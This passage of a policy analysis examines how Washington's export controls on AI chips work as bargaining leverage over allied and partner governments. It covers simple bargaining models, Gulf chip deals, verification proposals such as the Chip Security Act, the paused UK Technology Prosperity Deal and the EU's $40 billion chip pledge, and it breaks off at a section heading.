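The reputation calculation assumed that the other five buyers would stay as dependent. If they found other suppliers and halved their possible loss to 10, the United States would get only 52.5 units from each negotiation. It would have given up 25 units to gain 5. A government that uses its leverage on one buyer may therefore lose leverage over the rest.

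Chip companies make a version of this argument. According to Rhodium Group, Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, and other technology figures hold that tighter controls would speed up China's efforts to supply itself and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American computing power. Nvidia earns money from the sales that such controls prevent, so it has reason to argue this whether or not it is true. The claim is also about China, which has its own chipmakers and a government determined to do without American chips, while few American allies or partners have either.

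People outside the industry have applied this reasoning to friendly governments. The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that turning away the UAE and Saudi Arabia would leave an opening for China. The Trump administration used the same argument to defend its Gulf deals, according to Just Security, and some officials believed China was close behind and ready to offer alternatives.

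Timing is the main weakness of this argument. Hmaidi and Chang wrote in *US swings boldly to block China's AI progress* (February 2025) that buyers would have no choice but to follow American rules until China or another country could supply advanced chips. Pressure might make a government want to switch suppliers years before it could, and the Washington officials who applied it might be out of office by the time the government switched.

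Supporters of exports also say that selling chips ties buyers to American technology, much as a country with Huawei's 5G equipment must use Huawei's software. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* rejects the comparison because AI chips are general-purpose hardware that can run many companies' models. Once the chips are sold, American firms can't dictate how the buyer uses them or count on selling it anything else. If so, past sales give Washington less influence than the industry suggests, and Washington's leverage comes mainly from the buyer's next order.

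The industry's claim that American chips create a lasting dependence is also in tension with its warning that buyers will leave if Washington presses them, because dependent buyers can't leave quickly. A government might be able to leave faster after it has trained engineers and tested other hardware, but then the warning applies mainly to pressure that goes on for years.

### Compensation at signing

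A government that expects a condition to weaken it later can ask for something in return when it signs. If it gets enough, it has agreed to the later loss and been compensated for it. This follows from Wagner's point that a state which has already used its full advantage in one bargain must give something up to win concessions in another.

In the earlier example, the buyer lost 2.5 units in a later tax negotiation because it had been required to remove Chinese equipment, and the United States gained the same amount. Without this condition, the chip agreement would have given each side 20 units. If both governments foresee the tax negotiation and still want equal gains overall, the chip agreement will give the buyer 22.5 and the United States 17.5, so each will have gained 20 after the tax negotiation. The condition still constrains the buyer by weakening its position in the tax negotiation,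 but the chip agreement compensates it for that loss.

The AI Diffusion Rule openly offered compensation of this kind, a larger chip allowance for governments that gave Washington assurances. Every capped country was offered the same terms, however much the assurances might disadvantage it later, and a government that expected to lose more than it gained could only refuse.

Full compensation also requires both sides to care about the future as much as the present. If they value a unit in the later negotiation at half a unit today, the buyer receives an extra 1.25 at signing but still loses 2.5 later. Ministers who want to open a data centre before an election may discount the future even more heavily. Their successors will then have to negotiate from the weaker position.

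It is hard to check whether real buyers were compensated. Saudi Arabia announced $600 billion of investment in the United States alongside its chip deals, so the most visible payment went from the buyer to the seller. But the Saudis might have had to offer more, or accept fewer chips, if they had also refused American security terms. The financing and operating agreements behind such projects could show whether this is so, though NYU DRI notes that they are rarely public.

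Even generous compensation may not arrive if it consists of chips promised for later years. A buyer that removes its Chinese equipment now in return for five years of shipments will receive them all only if Washington keeps granting licences. Just Security questioned in 2025 whether the Gulf deals could survive a change of party control in Congress and the White House. The Democrats won Congress in November 2026, before most of the promised chips had been delivered.

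## The view that conditions are security terms that widen access

A buyer that refuses an American condition may get fewer chips, or none, rather than the same chips on easier terms. On this view, Washington restricts sales because chips leak to China and other rivals, and a buyer that can keep its chips secure gives officials a reason to sell it more.

In the earlier bargaining example, a buyer that had removed its Chinese equipment and faced a one-in-two chance of a cut-off got 43.75 units from the tax negotiation, compared with the 50 it would have got with no American chips to lose. But the chip agreement was worth 20 units to the buyer, so accepting the condition left it 13.75 units better off than going without chips. The buyer would be worse off if the chips were at stake in many disputes, because it would lose 25 units over four such negotiations, more than it gained from the chips.

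### Why Washington restricts the chips

BIS began restricting AI chip sales to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the licence requirement to many other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. In October 2024 it opened the validated end user programme to data centres in those countries. The Federal Register rule *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) required an operator to name its current and potential customers, describe its security and agree to inspections by US officials. Its government had to give the Commerce and State Departments assurances about how the chips would be used.

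In *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), BIS described an exchange in which operators that met American security requirements would get easier and more predictable access to chips. The White House gave a similar reason for the AI Diffusion Rule in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but it also wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails". Officials therefore had a commercial aim as well as a security one from the start.

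Diversion is a real problem, although its size is uncertain. Kit Conklin's Atlantic Council article *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era* gives an estimate of 140,000 advanced processors smuggled into China in 2024, and says that half of the advanced processors shipped to Malaysia in May 2025 ended up in China. Smugglers hide their trade, so both figures could be far off. Washington also has few people to check where chips end up. According to Conklin, BIS had one export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia, and traditional end-use inspections have covered less than 1 per cent of goods.

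The UAE's experience fits the claim that conditions widen access. Chavez records that Washington approved advanced chips for a Microsoft-run facility in the UAE, with limits on access and use, five months after Microsoft and G42 agreed their security terms. In November 2025, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced approvals for G42 itself and for Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips. The licence exemption followed in July 2026, but officials also cited Emirati investment and help against Iran when they granted it, so the sequence can't show how much of the access came from better security.

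### Verification in place of broader controls

When BIS distrusts a country's controls, it can require a licence for every buyer there. It did this to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil in November 2026. Thailand and Brazil belong to defence pacts with the United States, and the other three are partners. Conklin argues that if Washington knew where the chips were, it could avoid such measures and would no longer have to choose between restricting legitimate trade and tolerating smuggling.

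Conklin's article supports the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require exporters to verify the location of advanced chips, for example through site inspections or signals from the chips. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) suggests that better detection of smuggling may allow more flexible controls and open the way for more countries to receive "streamlined and larger shipments", but it doesn't oblige BIS to relax its controls. In November 2026 the Senate was considering whether to include the bill in the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

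The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already accepts reporting in place of a licence for some buyers. Its November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exempts companies with American headquarters from the new licence requirement in all five countries, provided BIS receives certain reports. A Malaysian company with an equally secure data centre still needs a licence. Conklin's recommendation to replace licences with reporting is therefore workable, but BIS has not offered local companies the same terms.

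Location data also gives officials only part of what they want to know, because a chip can stay in an approved building in Malaysia while a Chinese company uses it over a network. Conklin accepts this and would combine location data with checks on ownership and cloud customers. Washington might therefore also want ownership and customer information from a buyer that had agreed to location checks.

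### What a buyer gains from accepting conditions

Conditions can help a buyer with the US Congress, whose members may object to a sale that the president supports. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, its chairman, Brian Mast, said that exports required "confidence that they don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military", according to the committee's statement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over the alleged diversion of Nvidia processors to China, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) notes. After such a case, a foreign government that has passed two years of inspections can answer a suspicious committee better than a government that has only the president's promise.

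Published conditions may also survive a change of officials better than private understandings. Under the 2024 programme, BIS lists each approved data centre by name and location in its regulations, so a new administration that wanted to remove one would have to do so openly. G42 adopted its security measures while Joe Biden was president and got its own chip approval under Donald Trump, which suggests that a compliance record can carry over. But publishing a policy does not guarantee that it will last. BIS presented the AI Diffusion Rule as a three-year roadmap that would make policy predictable, and abandoned it after four months.

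The third benefit is protection for the data centre. Operators applying under the 2024 rule had to describe their controls on staff access, their cybersecurity and their plans for handling incidents. These measures make it harder to steal chips, customer data or trained models. Saudi officials want to train national AI models on Humain's chips, so they have their own reasons to want this protection.

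Some security conditions could weaken security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that location checks could give attackers a new way into chips that allied countries rely on. A buyer can reasonably welcome guards and staff vetting but object to changes in the chips.

### Five questions for telling a security term from a lever

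An official who wants a concession on tariffs can describe almost any demand as a security measure. The following questions help a buyer to judge one:

1. Would the demand reduce the diversion, theft or misuse of chips?
2. Has Washington published the criteria?
3. Do similar countries face the same terms?
4. Is there a review or an end date?
5. Can the buyer show that it has complied?

The first question is about purpose, and the others are about discretion. Even a demand with a sound purpose gives officials leverage if they can change it, apply it selectively or refuse to declare it met.

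American practice has been weakest in publishing the conditions. The Commerce Department made its November 2025 approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" without setting them out. In a January 2026 memo, the Middle East Institute urged the department to publish them and to fix the time between approval and delivery, since chips lose much of their value while a buyer waits. The institute wanted the Gulf approvals to become a repeatable model for countries in East Africa and South Asia. Chavez had already complained that Washington rarely explained why it restricted one country more than another, and proposed judging every country by its alignment with the United States, the intended use of the chips, the strength of its institutions and the size of the project. Congress called for "transparent, predictable, and timely" rules in the 2018 export-control law, which BIS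 quotes in the Diffusion Rule.

The table applies the questions to three terms a buyer might face: an inspection of its data centre, a ban on renting computing power to Chinese tenants, and a duty to invest as much in the United States as it spends on American chips.

| Question | Inspection | Ban on Chinese tenants | Matching investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduces diversion or misuse? | Yes | Yes, for large users | No |
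| Published criteria? | In the 2024 rule, but not for the 2025 Gulf approvals | Since November 2026, for large users | Possible |
| Same for similar countries? | Only under a common programme | Yes, if it matches the 2026 rule | Only if they can all afford it |
| Review or end date? | Needs to be written in | Needs to be written in | Ends when the buyer has paid |
| Can the buyer show compliance? | Yes, for the number of chips | Partly, because owners can be hidden | Yes |

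Inspection is the clearest security term of the three, because an inspector can count the chips and compare the total with the delivery records. Laiba Rehman points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that an operator expecting a visit can move incriminating equipment first, so inspections have to come at random or at very short notice. Surprise visits are more intrusive, and the buyer may want to limit what inspectors can ask for. The twice-yearly reports required under the 2024 rule could cover current customers and how they use the computing power. That information helps to catch front companies, but it also reveals how much the buyer depends on the chips.

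The security case for banning Chinese tenants rests on remote access, which American law generally allowed until November 2026. BIS concluded in 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A government that agreed to a ban before the new rule therefore accepted a stricter limit than American law placed on its neighbours.

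Export conditions can be compared with the new rule. A data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if it provides companies headquartered in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, equal to about 760 H100s. BIS considers applications case by case and exempts commercial systems that recommend products or posts. A ban with the same threshold and exemption looks like a security term. A ban that also covered a Chinese shop renting ten chips would do little more to prevent the training of advanced models, and would mostly reduce the buyer's trade with China.

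**Matching investment** does well on several of the five questions. Washington could publish a formula, the buyer could prove payment with bank records, and the obligation would end once the money arrived. Yet a chip in Riyadh is just as easy to smuggle after the Saudi government has paid for a data centre in Texas. A supporter could reply that the investment acts as a deposit, which Washington could freeze if the buyer let chips go to China. But Washington could also freeze it over an oil price or a UN vote, which would give it leverage on any subject. A term that fails the first question is therefore hard to defend as a security measure, however well it does on the other four.

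### When one official decides

The main objection is that the exporting government can still use a term written for security to pressure the buyer in other negotiations if one official decides whether the buyer has met it. The official can call an inspection report incomplete or keep asking for another visit until a tariff dispute is over, citing security each time.

The November 2026 rule gives the Commerce Secretary considerable discretion. The secretary, Howard Lutnick, determined that the five countries posed a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The secretary can add any other country after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The rule also lists import restrictions among the possible penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, so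 a government that failed to stop chip smuggling could lose American customers for goods such as furniture or steel.

The process is harder to abuse because the four departments that review licences also decide together which data centres qualify under the 2024 programme. An official who wanted to use an application as leverage in a trade dispute would have to persuade colleagues with other priorities. But a president who wanted to link chips to trade could overrule them all, whatever the criteria.

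In the bargaining example, whether the condition helps or hurts the buyer depends on this discretion. Removing Chinese equipment raised the buyer's loss in a cut-off from 20 units to 30. Suppose it also gave the buyer a clean security record, which reduced the chance of a cut-off from one half to one fifth. The buyer would then get 47.5 units from the tax negotiation, compared with 46.25 without the condition. If officials could ignore the record, the chance would stay at one half and the buyer would get only 43.75.

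A buyer could therefore accept strict inspections and bargain over who judges the results. It might ask for an independent auditor, a deadline for BIS to respond, and automatic renewal unless BIS gives written reasons tied to the security of the chips. BIS already relies on independent laboratories to test chips bound for China, so outside verification would not be new. Washington could still withdraw the whole arrangement, but it could not as easily punish the buyer quietly by leaving an application undecided.

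## Has Washington tied chip access to unrelated demands on allies?

On 25 August 2025, President Trump threatened to restrict exports of American chips to countries that tax or regulate American technology companies. Digital taxes have no bearing on whether chips reach China, so the threat clearly tied chip access to an unrelated demand. No restriction appears to have followed. Two other cases come close to this kind of linkage. Four days before the threat, the European Union had promised to buy $40 billion of AI chips in a deal mainly about tariffs. In December 2025, the United States suspended a technology agreement with Britain because of disputes over tax, online safety and food. Tariffs were at stake each time, and they explain more of European governments' behavior than chips do.

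### The threat over digital taxes

A digital services tax is a levy on the revenue that large technology companies earn from a country's users. Britain charges 2 per cent on search engines, social media and online marketplaces. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) explains that the tax applies only to firms with revenues above £500 million worldwide and £25 million from British users, and that most firms that large are American. France, Italy and Spain, also NATO allies, have similar taxes. The EU also regulates the biggest platforms through the Digital Markets Act, which concerns competition, and the Digital Services Act, which concerns illegal and harmful content.

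Trump's post attacked all of these measures without naming a country. Butler reports in *Trump threatens tariffs on nations imposing digital taxes on US tech* that he threatened "substantial" tariffs and "export restrictions on our highly protected technology and chips" unless governments showed American companies respect. European officials had some reason to take the threat of export restrictions seriously, because the administration had already traded export licences for something other than security. Earlier that year, the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD had agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from chip sales in China in exchange for licences.

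The European Commission, the EU's executive, did not give way. The next day it called regulation of the European economy a "sovereign right", as Bloomberg Tax's *EU Defends Digital Taxes After Trump Calls Them Unfair on US* (2025) reports. It had already told Washington that changes to the two digital laws were "not on the table".

BIS had decided not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, so to carry out the threat, officials would have had to revive it or write another rule. They appear to have done neither. Coates (2026), in *Trump threatens "big tariff" on UK over digital tax*, describes the export controls of August 2025 as a threat and mentions none that Trump imposed. BIS added licence requirements for five countries in November 2026, but none of them was in Europe.

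The threat also seems to have changed little in the countries it targeted. Canada, another NATO ally, scrapped its digital tax in June 2025, two months before Trump mentioned chips, although it is sometimes cited as a government that gave in to the threat. Prime Minister Mark Carney dropped the tax to restart trade talks, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Stands by Digital Tax After Canada Bows to Trump Pressure* (2025).

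Britain was willing to discuss its digital services tax with Washington before the chip threat, and Chatham House's *Putting the Digital Services Tax on the table in US negotiations* (2025) criticised the government for this in April 2025. Britain got a tariff deal in May without cutting the tax, and kept the tax in its budget that November, three months after the chip threat. The EU left its two laws in place. In June 2026 Trump complained that European countries were discussing the "imminent" introduction of digital taxes. If he was right, the earlier threat had not deterred new taxes either.

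Trump responded that month by threatening any country that imposed such a tax with "a 100% TARIFF on any and all Goods" it sent to the United States. The tariff would override existing trade deals. *Trump threatens 100% tax on European imports*, an Associated Press report (Binkley, 2026), mentions no threat to chip exports. Two months earlier, Trump had also warned Britain of a "big tariff", as Sutherland (2026) reported in *Time*.

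The administration does not seem to have explained why it dropped the chip threat. One likely reason is that a chip restriction costs the United States sales, while a tariff brings in revenue, at least at first. Another is that a 100 per cent tariff would hit European exporters at once, whereas a European government could manage for months without a refused chip order while its existing data centres kept running. Binkley notes, however, that it was unclear how Trump would put the tariff threat into effect or which countries he would hit first.

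### The Technology Prosperity Deal

Trump and the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced the Technology Prosperity Deal on 18 September 2025. It covers AI, civil nuclear energy, fusion and quantum technology. The third section of the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* links the deal to trade, stating that it "becomes operative alongside substantive progress" on formalising and carrying out the Economic Prosperity Deal, a separate agreement of May 2025 in which the United States had agreed to lower some tariffs on British goods.

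The memorandum does not define "substantive progress" or specify who judges it. It creates no legal obligations and commits no money. Either government can end it by written notice, which takes effect after 180 days if they cannot agree on a date. Washington could therefore have let the cooperation lapse even without the trade clause. Under that clause, however, Britain had accepted that cooperation on technology would wait for progress on trade, so Washington could hold back without giving notice or appearing to break its word.

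Chips are a small part of the memorandum. The two governments intend to promote exports of "the full stack of chips, data centers, and models", help researchers get access to compute, and support new AI hardware. The memorandum does not promise Britain any quantity of chips, and it sets no licence terms or security requirements for British buyers.

The chip commitments were in the companies' announcements. Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google, CoreWeave and others pledged £31 billion of investment alongside the deal, mostly for AI infrastructure. Nvidia said it would deploy 120,000 advanced processors in Britain, and OpenAI announced a computing project called Stargate UK, according to The European's *UK and U.S unveil landmark tech pact with £250bn investment surge*. When a press release presents the pledges and the memorandum together, readers can easily assume that suspending one would suspend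 the other.

The suspension came after three months. British officials confirmed on 16 December 2025 that the United States had paused the deal, as ARY News' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (2025), a Reuters report, records. American officials were frustrated by three British policies. Fattahi (2025), in *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal*, an analysis for a British research group, sets out what was at stake in each:

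- The digital services tax raised about £800 million a year.
- Food rules kept out chlorinated poultry and hormone-treated beef. The May trade deal had admitted 13,000 tonnes of American beef, but only if it was hormone-free.
- The Online Safety Act allowed fines of up to 10 per cent of a platform's worldwide revenue, and ministers had just proposed new restrictions on chatbots.

None of these demands concerns smuggled chips or the security of British data centres, so they fail the first of the five questions for distinguishing a security term from a bargaining lever.

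British ministers replied that they would not negotiate away digital regulation or the tax. The trade secretary, Peter Kyle, had gone to the United States the week before to meet officials and technology companies, and the two sides agreed to continue talks in January. Talks on the deal had restarted by February but stalled on the digital tax and online safety. Bloomberg Tax's *UK Defends Digital Services Tax as Fair Amid Trump Tariff Threat* (2026) reports that the Treasury was still calling the tax "fair" and "proportionate" in April.

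The British position softened in August 2026, after the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that the tariff threats were "not a bluff". Ventura (2026), in *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*, calls the government's response a concession, though it was a modest one. Andy Burnham's new government was willing to discuss the tax, but Kirkwood cites a report that it would replace the tax with "a global solution" once one existed, rather than simply scrap it. Britain introduced the tax in 2020 as a stopgap until governments agreed on international tax reform, so a promise to replace it after such an agreement comes close to restating the original policy.

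By late October 2026 the deal had been only partly revived, and its future was uncertain. Britain had kept both the tax and the Online Safety Act.

**Effect on chip shipments.** Neither the Reuters report nor Fattahi's analysis mentions Washington stopping a chip shipment or refusing a licence. Fattahi notes that Microsoft's supercomputer project and Google's data centre at Waltham Cross rested on separate commercial agreements and could go ahead without the memorandum. Companies did abandon some of their investment pledges in 2026, which would reduce the number of chips reaching Britain, but these were company decisions rather than a government withholding chips. The dispute could have influenced such decisions indirectly. Fattahi expected prolonged uncertainty to affect the timing and scope of investment, and a firm that doubts Britain's relations with Washington has a reason to build elsewhere.

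Fattahi sees the suspension as proof of unequal dependence, because Britain needed the deal to show that it could attract investment after leaving the EU, while for Washington it was one of many. This fairly describes who wanted the deal more, but the pause mostly deprived Britain of research programmes, faster nuclear licensing and some prestige. Britain could do without these for a while, and it went eight months without giving up any of the three policies. The British government even continued to treat the deal as a model. Martuscelli (2026) reports in *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU* that in June 2026, with the talks still stalled, Kyle proposed that Britain and the EU explore a similar partnership.

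The case shows that a condition an ally accepts at signing may come up again in a dispute on another subject. But this agreement covered technology cooperation, its condition was vague, and its benefits were slow to arrive. A similar clause in an agreement on chip licences would have given Washington more to withhold.

### The European Union's $40 billion of chips

The EU has no defence treaty with the United States, although 23 of its 27 members belong to NATO. Trump and Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, shook hands on a trade agreement at Turnberry in Scotland in July 2025. The Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025) set out the terms on 21 August. Most of its 19 points concern tariffs, standards and regulation. The fifth covers both chips and a plan for the EU to buy $750 billion of American energy.

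According to that paragraph, the EU "intends to purchase" at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also "plans to work with" the United States to adopt and maintain security requirements in line with American ones, so that technology does not leak to "destinations of concern", which the South China Morning Post takes to mean China. The United States will "endeavour to facilitate" the exports after the EU has put those requirements in place.

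Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said the Americans had told him that the chips should stay in Europe, benefit the European economy and not be "transshipped somewhere else". He said many European buyers were "absolutely ready" to accept safeguards against transshipment, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US-EU Trade Framework Includes Export Control, Chip Purchase Commitments*. By his account, the security promise is an ordinary condition against diversion, and the EU gave up little by making it because it wanted the same thing.

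The Commission had also brought chips into the trade talks itself. The AI Diffusion Rule would have capped sales to 17 EU members while exempting the other ten, and Šefčovič said this was "one of the first issues" he raised. BIS had dropped the caps for every country by the time of the handshake, so it cannot be shown that the EU gave anything in return. But because of the rule, a trade commissioner had to ask for access that European buyers had taken for granted. This is some support for the view that export controls strengthen Washington's bargaining position before anyone makes a threat.

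In a September 2025 analysis for CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic relations, Chavez looked for the money behind the EU's $40 billion chip pledge. He found a little over $2 billion for "AI Factories", a network of public supercomputing centres, and more than $23 billion for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. With the existing supercomputer budget, the total was about $26 billion. Because much of that was for buildings and running costs, the pledge was at least $14 billion short. The energy pledge runs to 2028, but the chip pledge has no deadline and no named buyer. Chavez saw three ways to reach $40 billion: allow many more years, enlarge the EU's budget, or count purchases by member states outside the EU's joint supercomputing programme.

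Counting other purchases would make the promise much easier to keep and a much smaller concession, because European governments would have bought many of those chips anyway. If European centres were already going to spend $40 billion on Nvidia's chips over ten years, the EU gave up only the chance to buy from another supplier.

The purchase also weakens Trump's threat to withhold chips. He made the threat four days after the joint statement, when his own negotiators had just persuaded the EU to buy the chips. In the bargaining formula, a $40 billion order raises *u*, the American loss from a cut-off.

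Chavez was more concerned than Šefčovič about the other promise, on security requirements. He expected Washington to keep its discretion and approve particular operators and sites, perhaps with inspections and reports, much as it does under the validated end user programme. Some EU members could then get chips more easily than others, as they would have under the Diffusion Rule. He judged the framework's practical effect neutral for now, but saw a risk that new conditions would slow European purchases.

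The two sides have carried out the tariff terms, though slowly. The EU rushed to finish after Trump threatened 25 per cent tariffs on cars and car parts if it missed a 4 July 2026 deadline (Huang, *EU fast-tracks US tariff deal, adds three Trump safeguards*, 2026). The European Parliament approved the deal by 440 votes to 151, and the member states gave final approval on 25 June (The Straits Times, *EU-US trade deal to take effect before Trump deadline*, 2026). The deal sets a 15 per cent tariff on most EU exports.

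The chip terms have had much less visible effect. There is no clear public evidence that the $40 billion pledge has led the EU to buy any extra chips, or that the EU has adopted the security requirements. In *All the trade promises*, Gijs, Munster and colleagues (2026) found a year after the handshake that many of the commitments were proving hard to keep, and that the energy pledge had never been realistic. The chip pledge has the same weakness, since the Commission promised purchases it does not have the money to make.

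Recent disputes suggest that the US and the EU still disagree about what alignment means. In November 2026 the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, threatened restrictions on trade with China that could hit ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. Šefčovič said the EU's own export controls were effective and there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). The EU wanted any such limits "agreed not imposed", according to The Star's *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML's China business* (2026).

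That same month, several EU countries objected to an American plan to widen Pax Silica, an alliance on AI supply chains, into a broader economic security pact. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) lists vague definitions and risks to their freedom to regulate among the countries' concerns. Neither dispute is about the AI chips that Europe buys, but both show that the EU's 2025 promise to bring its security requirements into line with American ones had not stopped it from arguing, fifteen months later, over who decides what those requirements are.

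The joint statement also includes concessions on digital policy, but nothing in the text makes chip exports depend on them. The EU confirmed that it would not adopt network usage fees, which telecom operators would collect from large online services, and both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The statement uses only the word "endeavour" for chips, but it ties American car tariffs to a specific European action. Those tariffs will fall to a stated rate from the first day of the month in which the Commission proposes its own tariff cuts, which shows that American negotiators could write a precise condition when they wanted one.

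*EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now* (Stan, 2026) adds that Parliament's vote left open whether the two digital laws would survive American trade pressure. If the EU does weaken them, the car industry will be a more obvious explanation than the supply of chips.

### Separating chips from tariffs

The earlier bargaining example can show why the two kinds of pressure are hard to tell apart. The buyer's share of a tax negotiation was 50 − *p*(*a* − *u*)/2, where *p* is the chance that failed talks lead to a chip cut-off, *a* is the buyer's loss from one and *u* is the American loss. Suppose that failed talks may also lead to tariffs, with probability *q*, and that the tariffs would cost the buyer *b* and the United States *v*. If the losses simply add up, the same steps give the buyer

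50 − *p*(*a* − *u*)/2 − *q*(*b* − *v*)/2

Suppose a chip cut-off and a tariff would each mean a loss of 20 units for the buyer and 5 for the United States. If both governments put the chance of tariffs at 80 per cent and the chance of a cut-off at 10 per cent, the tariff threat reduces what the buyer gets by 6 units and the chip threat by 0.75, leaving it with 43.25. Swapping the two probabilities gives the same result, so someone who sees only the final agreement cannot tell which threat did more to produce it.

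The effects of the two threats are easier to separate when one changes and the other stays roughly the same, as more or less happened with Britain. Britain kept its tax after the August 2025 threat, which covered both tariffs and chips, but agreed to talk after the 2026 threats, which covered only tariffs. If fear for its chip supply had been the main pressure on the British government, it should have been more willing to negotiate in 2025 than in 2026.

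The comparison is far from exact, because the 100 per cent tariff threatened in 2026 was much larger than the "substantial" tariffs threatened in 2025, and Britain had a new prime minister. Ministers might also still have had the chip threat in mind. Still, Canada dropped its tax before anyone had mentioned chips, and the EU hurried its tariff law through to protect its carmakers. Both times, governments gave way to tariffs without a chip threat, and there is no known case of a European or Canadian government giving way to a chip threat without tariffs.

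| Case | American demand | Chip access named? | Anything withheld? | What the other side conceded | What else explains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of August 2025 | End digital taxes and rules that hit American firms | Yes, together with tariffs | No known chip restriction | Nothing clear; Canada had dropped its tax in June | Tariff threat and earlier trade talks |
| Threat of June 2026 | No digital taxes | No, only a 100 per cent tariff | No known chip restriction | Britain agreed to discuss its tax | Tariff threat; new British government |
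| Technology Prosperity Deal | Changes to British tax, online safety and food rules | Not as a condition | Cooperation under the deal, but no known chip shipment | No repeal by late October 2026 | Tariff threats; hopes of a wider trade deal |
| EU–US joint statement | Buy $40 billion of chips and match American security requirements | Yes | No known chip shipment | Non-binding promises on both | Lower tariffs; the EU's own wish for chips and for less diversion |

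A tariff threat can also change an ally's policy without a specific demand. *Warehouse tax ‘dropped over fears of Trump trade war’* (Armstrong, 2026) reports a claim that Burnham's government dropped plans for a "warehouse tax" because it feared a trade war with Trump. If the claim is true, this is the kind of unannounced concession that researchers seldom find. Chips played no visible part in it.

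However, Drezner found that allies tend to put pressure on each other in private, so public threats are an incomplete record. The British case shows that private contacts can take time to become public. Days before Burnham took office, British diplomats tried to reassure Trump officials that he would not target American technology companies, but this was not revealed until September, in PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). An American official may have mentioned chip licences in a similar conversation that nobody has reported.

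The threat of August 2025 may also have had a lasting effect. European governments could no longer assume that a tax dispute posed no risk to their chip supply, even if the risk was slight, and the president had never withdrawn the threat. The Atlantic Council warns that AI policy between the EU and the United States could drift into "managed interdependence", with unequal leverage and improvised bargaining, and it lists unpredictable American export policy as one barrier to cooperation. The evidence from Europe shows improvised bargaining more clearly than unequal leverage, because Washington raised chip access once, got no visible concession and went back to tariffs.

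Stronger linkage may be hard to find in US dealings with Britain, Canada and the largest EU economies, because the Diffusion Rule exempted them from its caps and BIS has had little reason to delay their orders. Washington can more easily press governments that need a licence for each large purchase. The investment demands in a draft American rule of early 2026 and the terms of Malaysia's trade agreement are more relevant to those governments.

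## Have conditions lasted when governments pushed back?

Washington has twice dropped limits on AI chips that friendly governments objected to. In May 2025 it abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule's national caps before they took effect, and in July 2026 it exempted the UAE's government and a short list of companies from licensing. Allied protests were probably a minor cause of the first decision, since American companies and a new president wanted the same result. The UAE won the second after more than two years of concessions, and it must still meet conditions, including that its main AI company become American by April 2027.

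### Protests against the Diffusion Rule

The countries that faced caps included the NATO allies Poland, Portugal and the Baltic states, neutral Switzerland, and Israel, a close partner without a mutual defence treaty.

Shortly before the rule came out, Matthew Eitel, chief of staff at the think tank CEPA, predicted in a CEPA article that India, Singapore, Vietnam and Mexico would conclude that Washington trusted them to help build the chips but not to buy them. He expected the EU to complain that the caps favoured American cloud companies over European ones. He thought the EU might even use an untested law against economic coercion, or examine whether the American reporting requirements broke European data law.

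Governments complained quickly. Poland and the Baltic states were deeply concerned and, "some would say, furious", according to a second article for CEPA, by Eitel and Pablo Chavez. The European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, raised the matter in his early talks with the Trump administration. India and Israel also complained, although the Carnegie Endowment considered both natural allies of the new president.

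Chavez and Eitel argued that Poland and the Baltic states were poor targets for the caps. The four countries belonged to the main export-control regimes and had promised to prevent diversion, and American companies had put billions of dollars into Polish data centres and research. Chavez and Eitel said that officials with security concerns should state them and set a standard the countries could meet. They also proposed that President Trump announce the countries' promotion to the top group at the Munich Security Conference that February. In return, they suggested, he could expect higher defence spending and some help with his complaints about EU regulation of American technology companies. So even advocates for the excluded allies treated chip access as something to exchange for policies on other subjects.

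The promotion to the favoured group did not happen. On 8 May, the Carnegie Endowment was still recommending that the administration add Israel, Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and much of eastern Europe to the group. The administration dropped the rule days later.

### Why the administration dropped the rule

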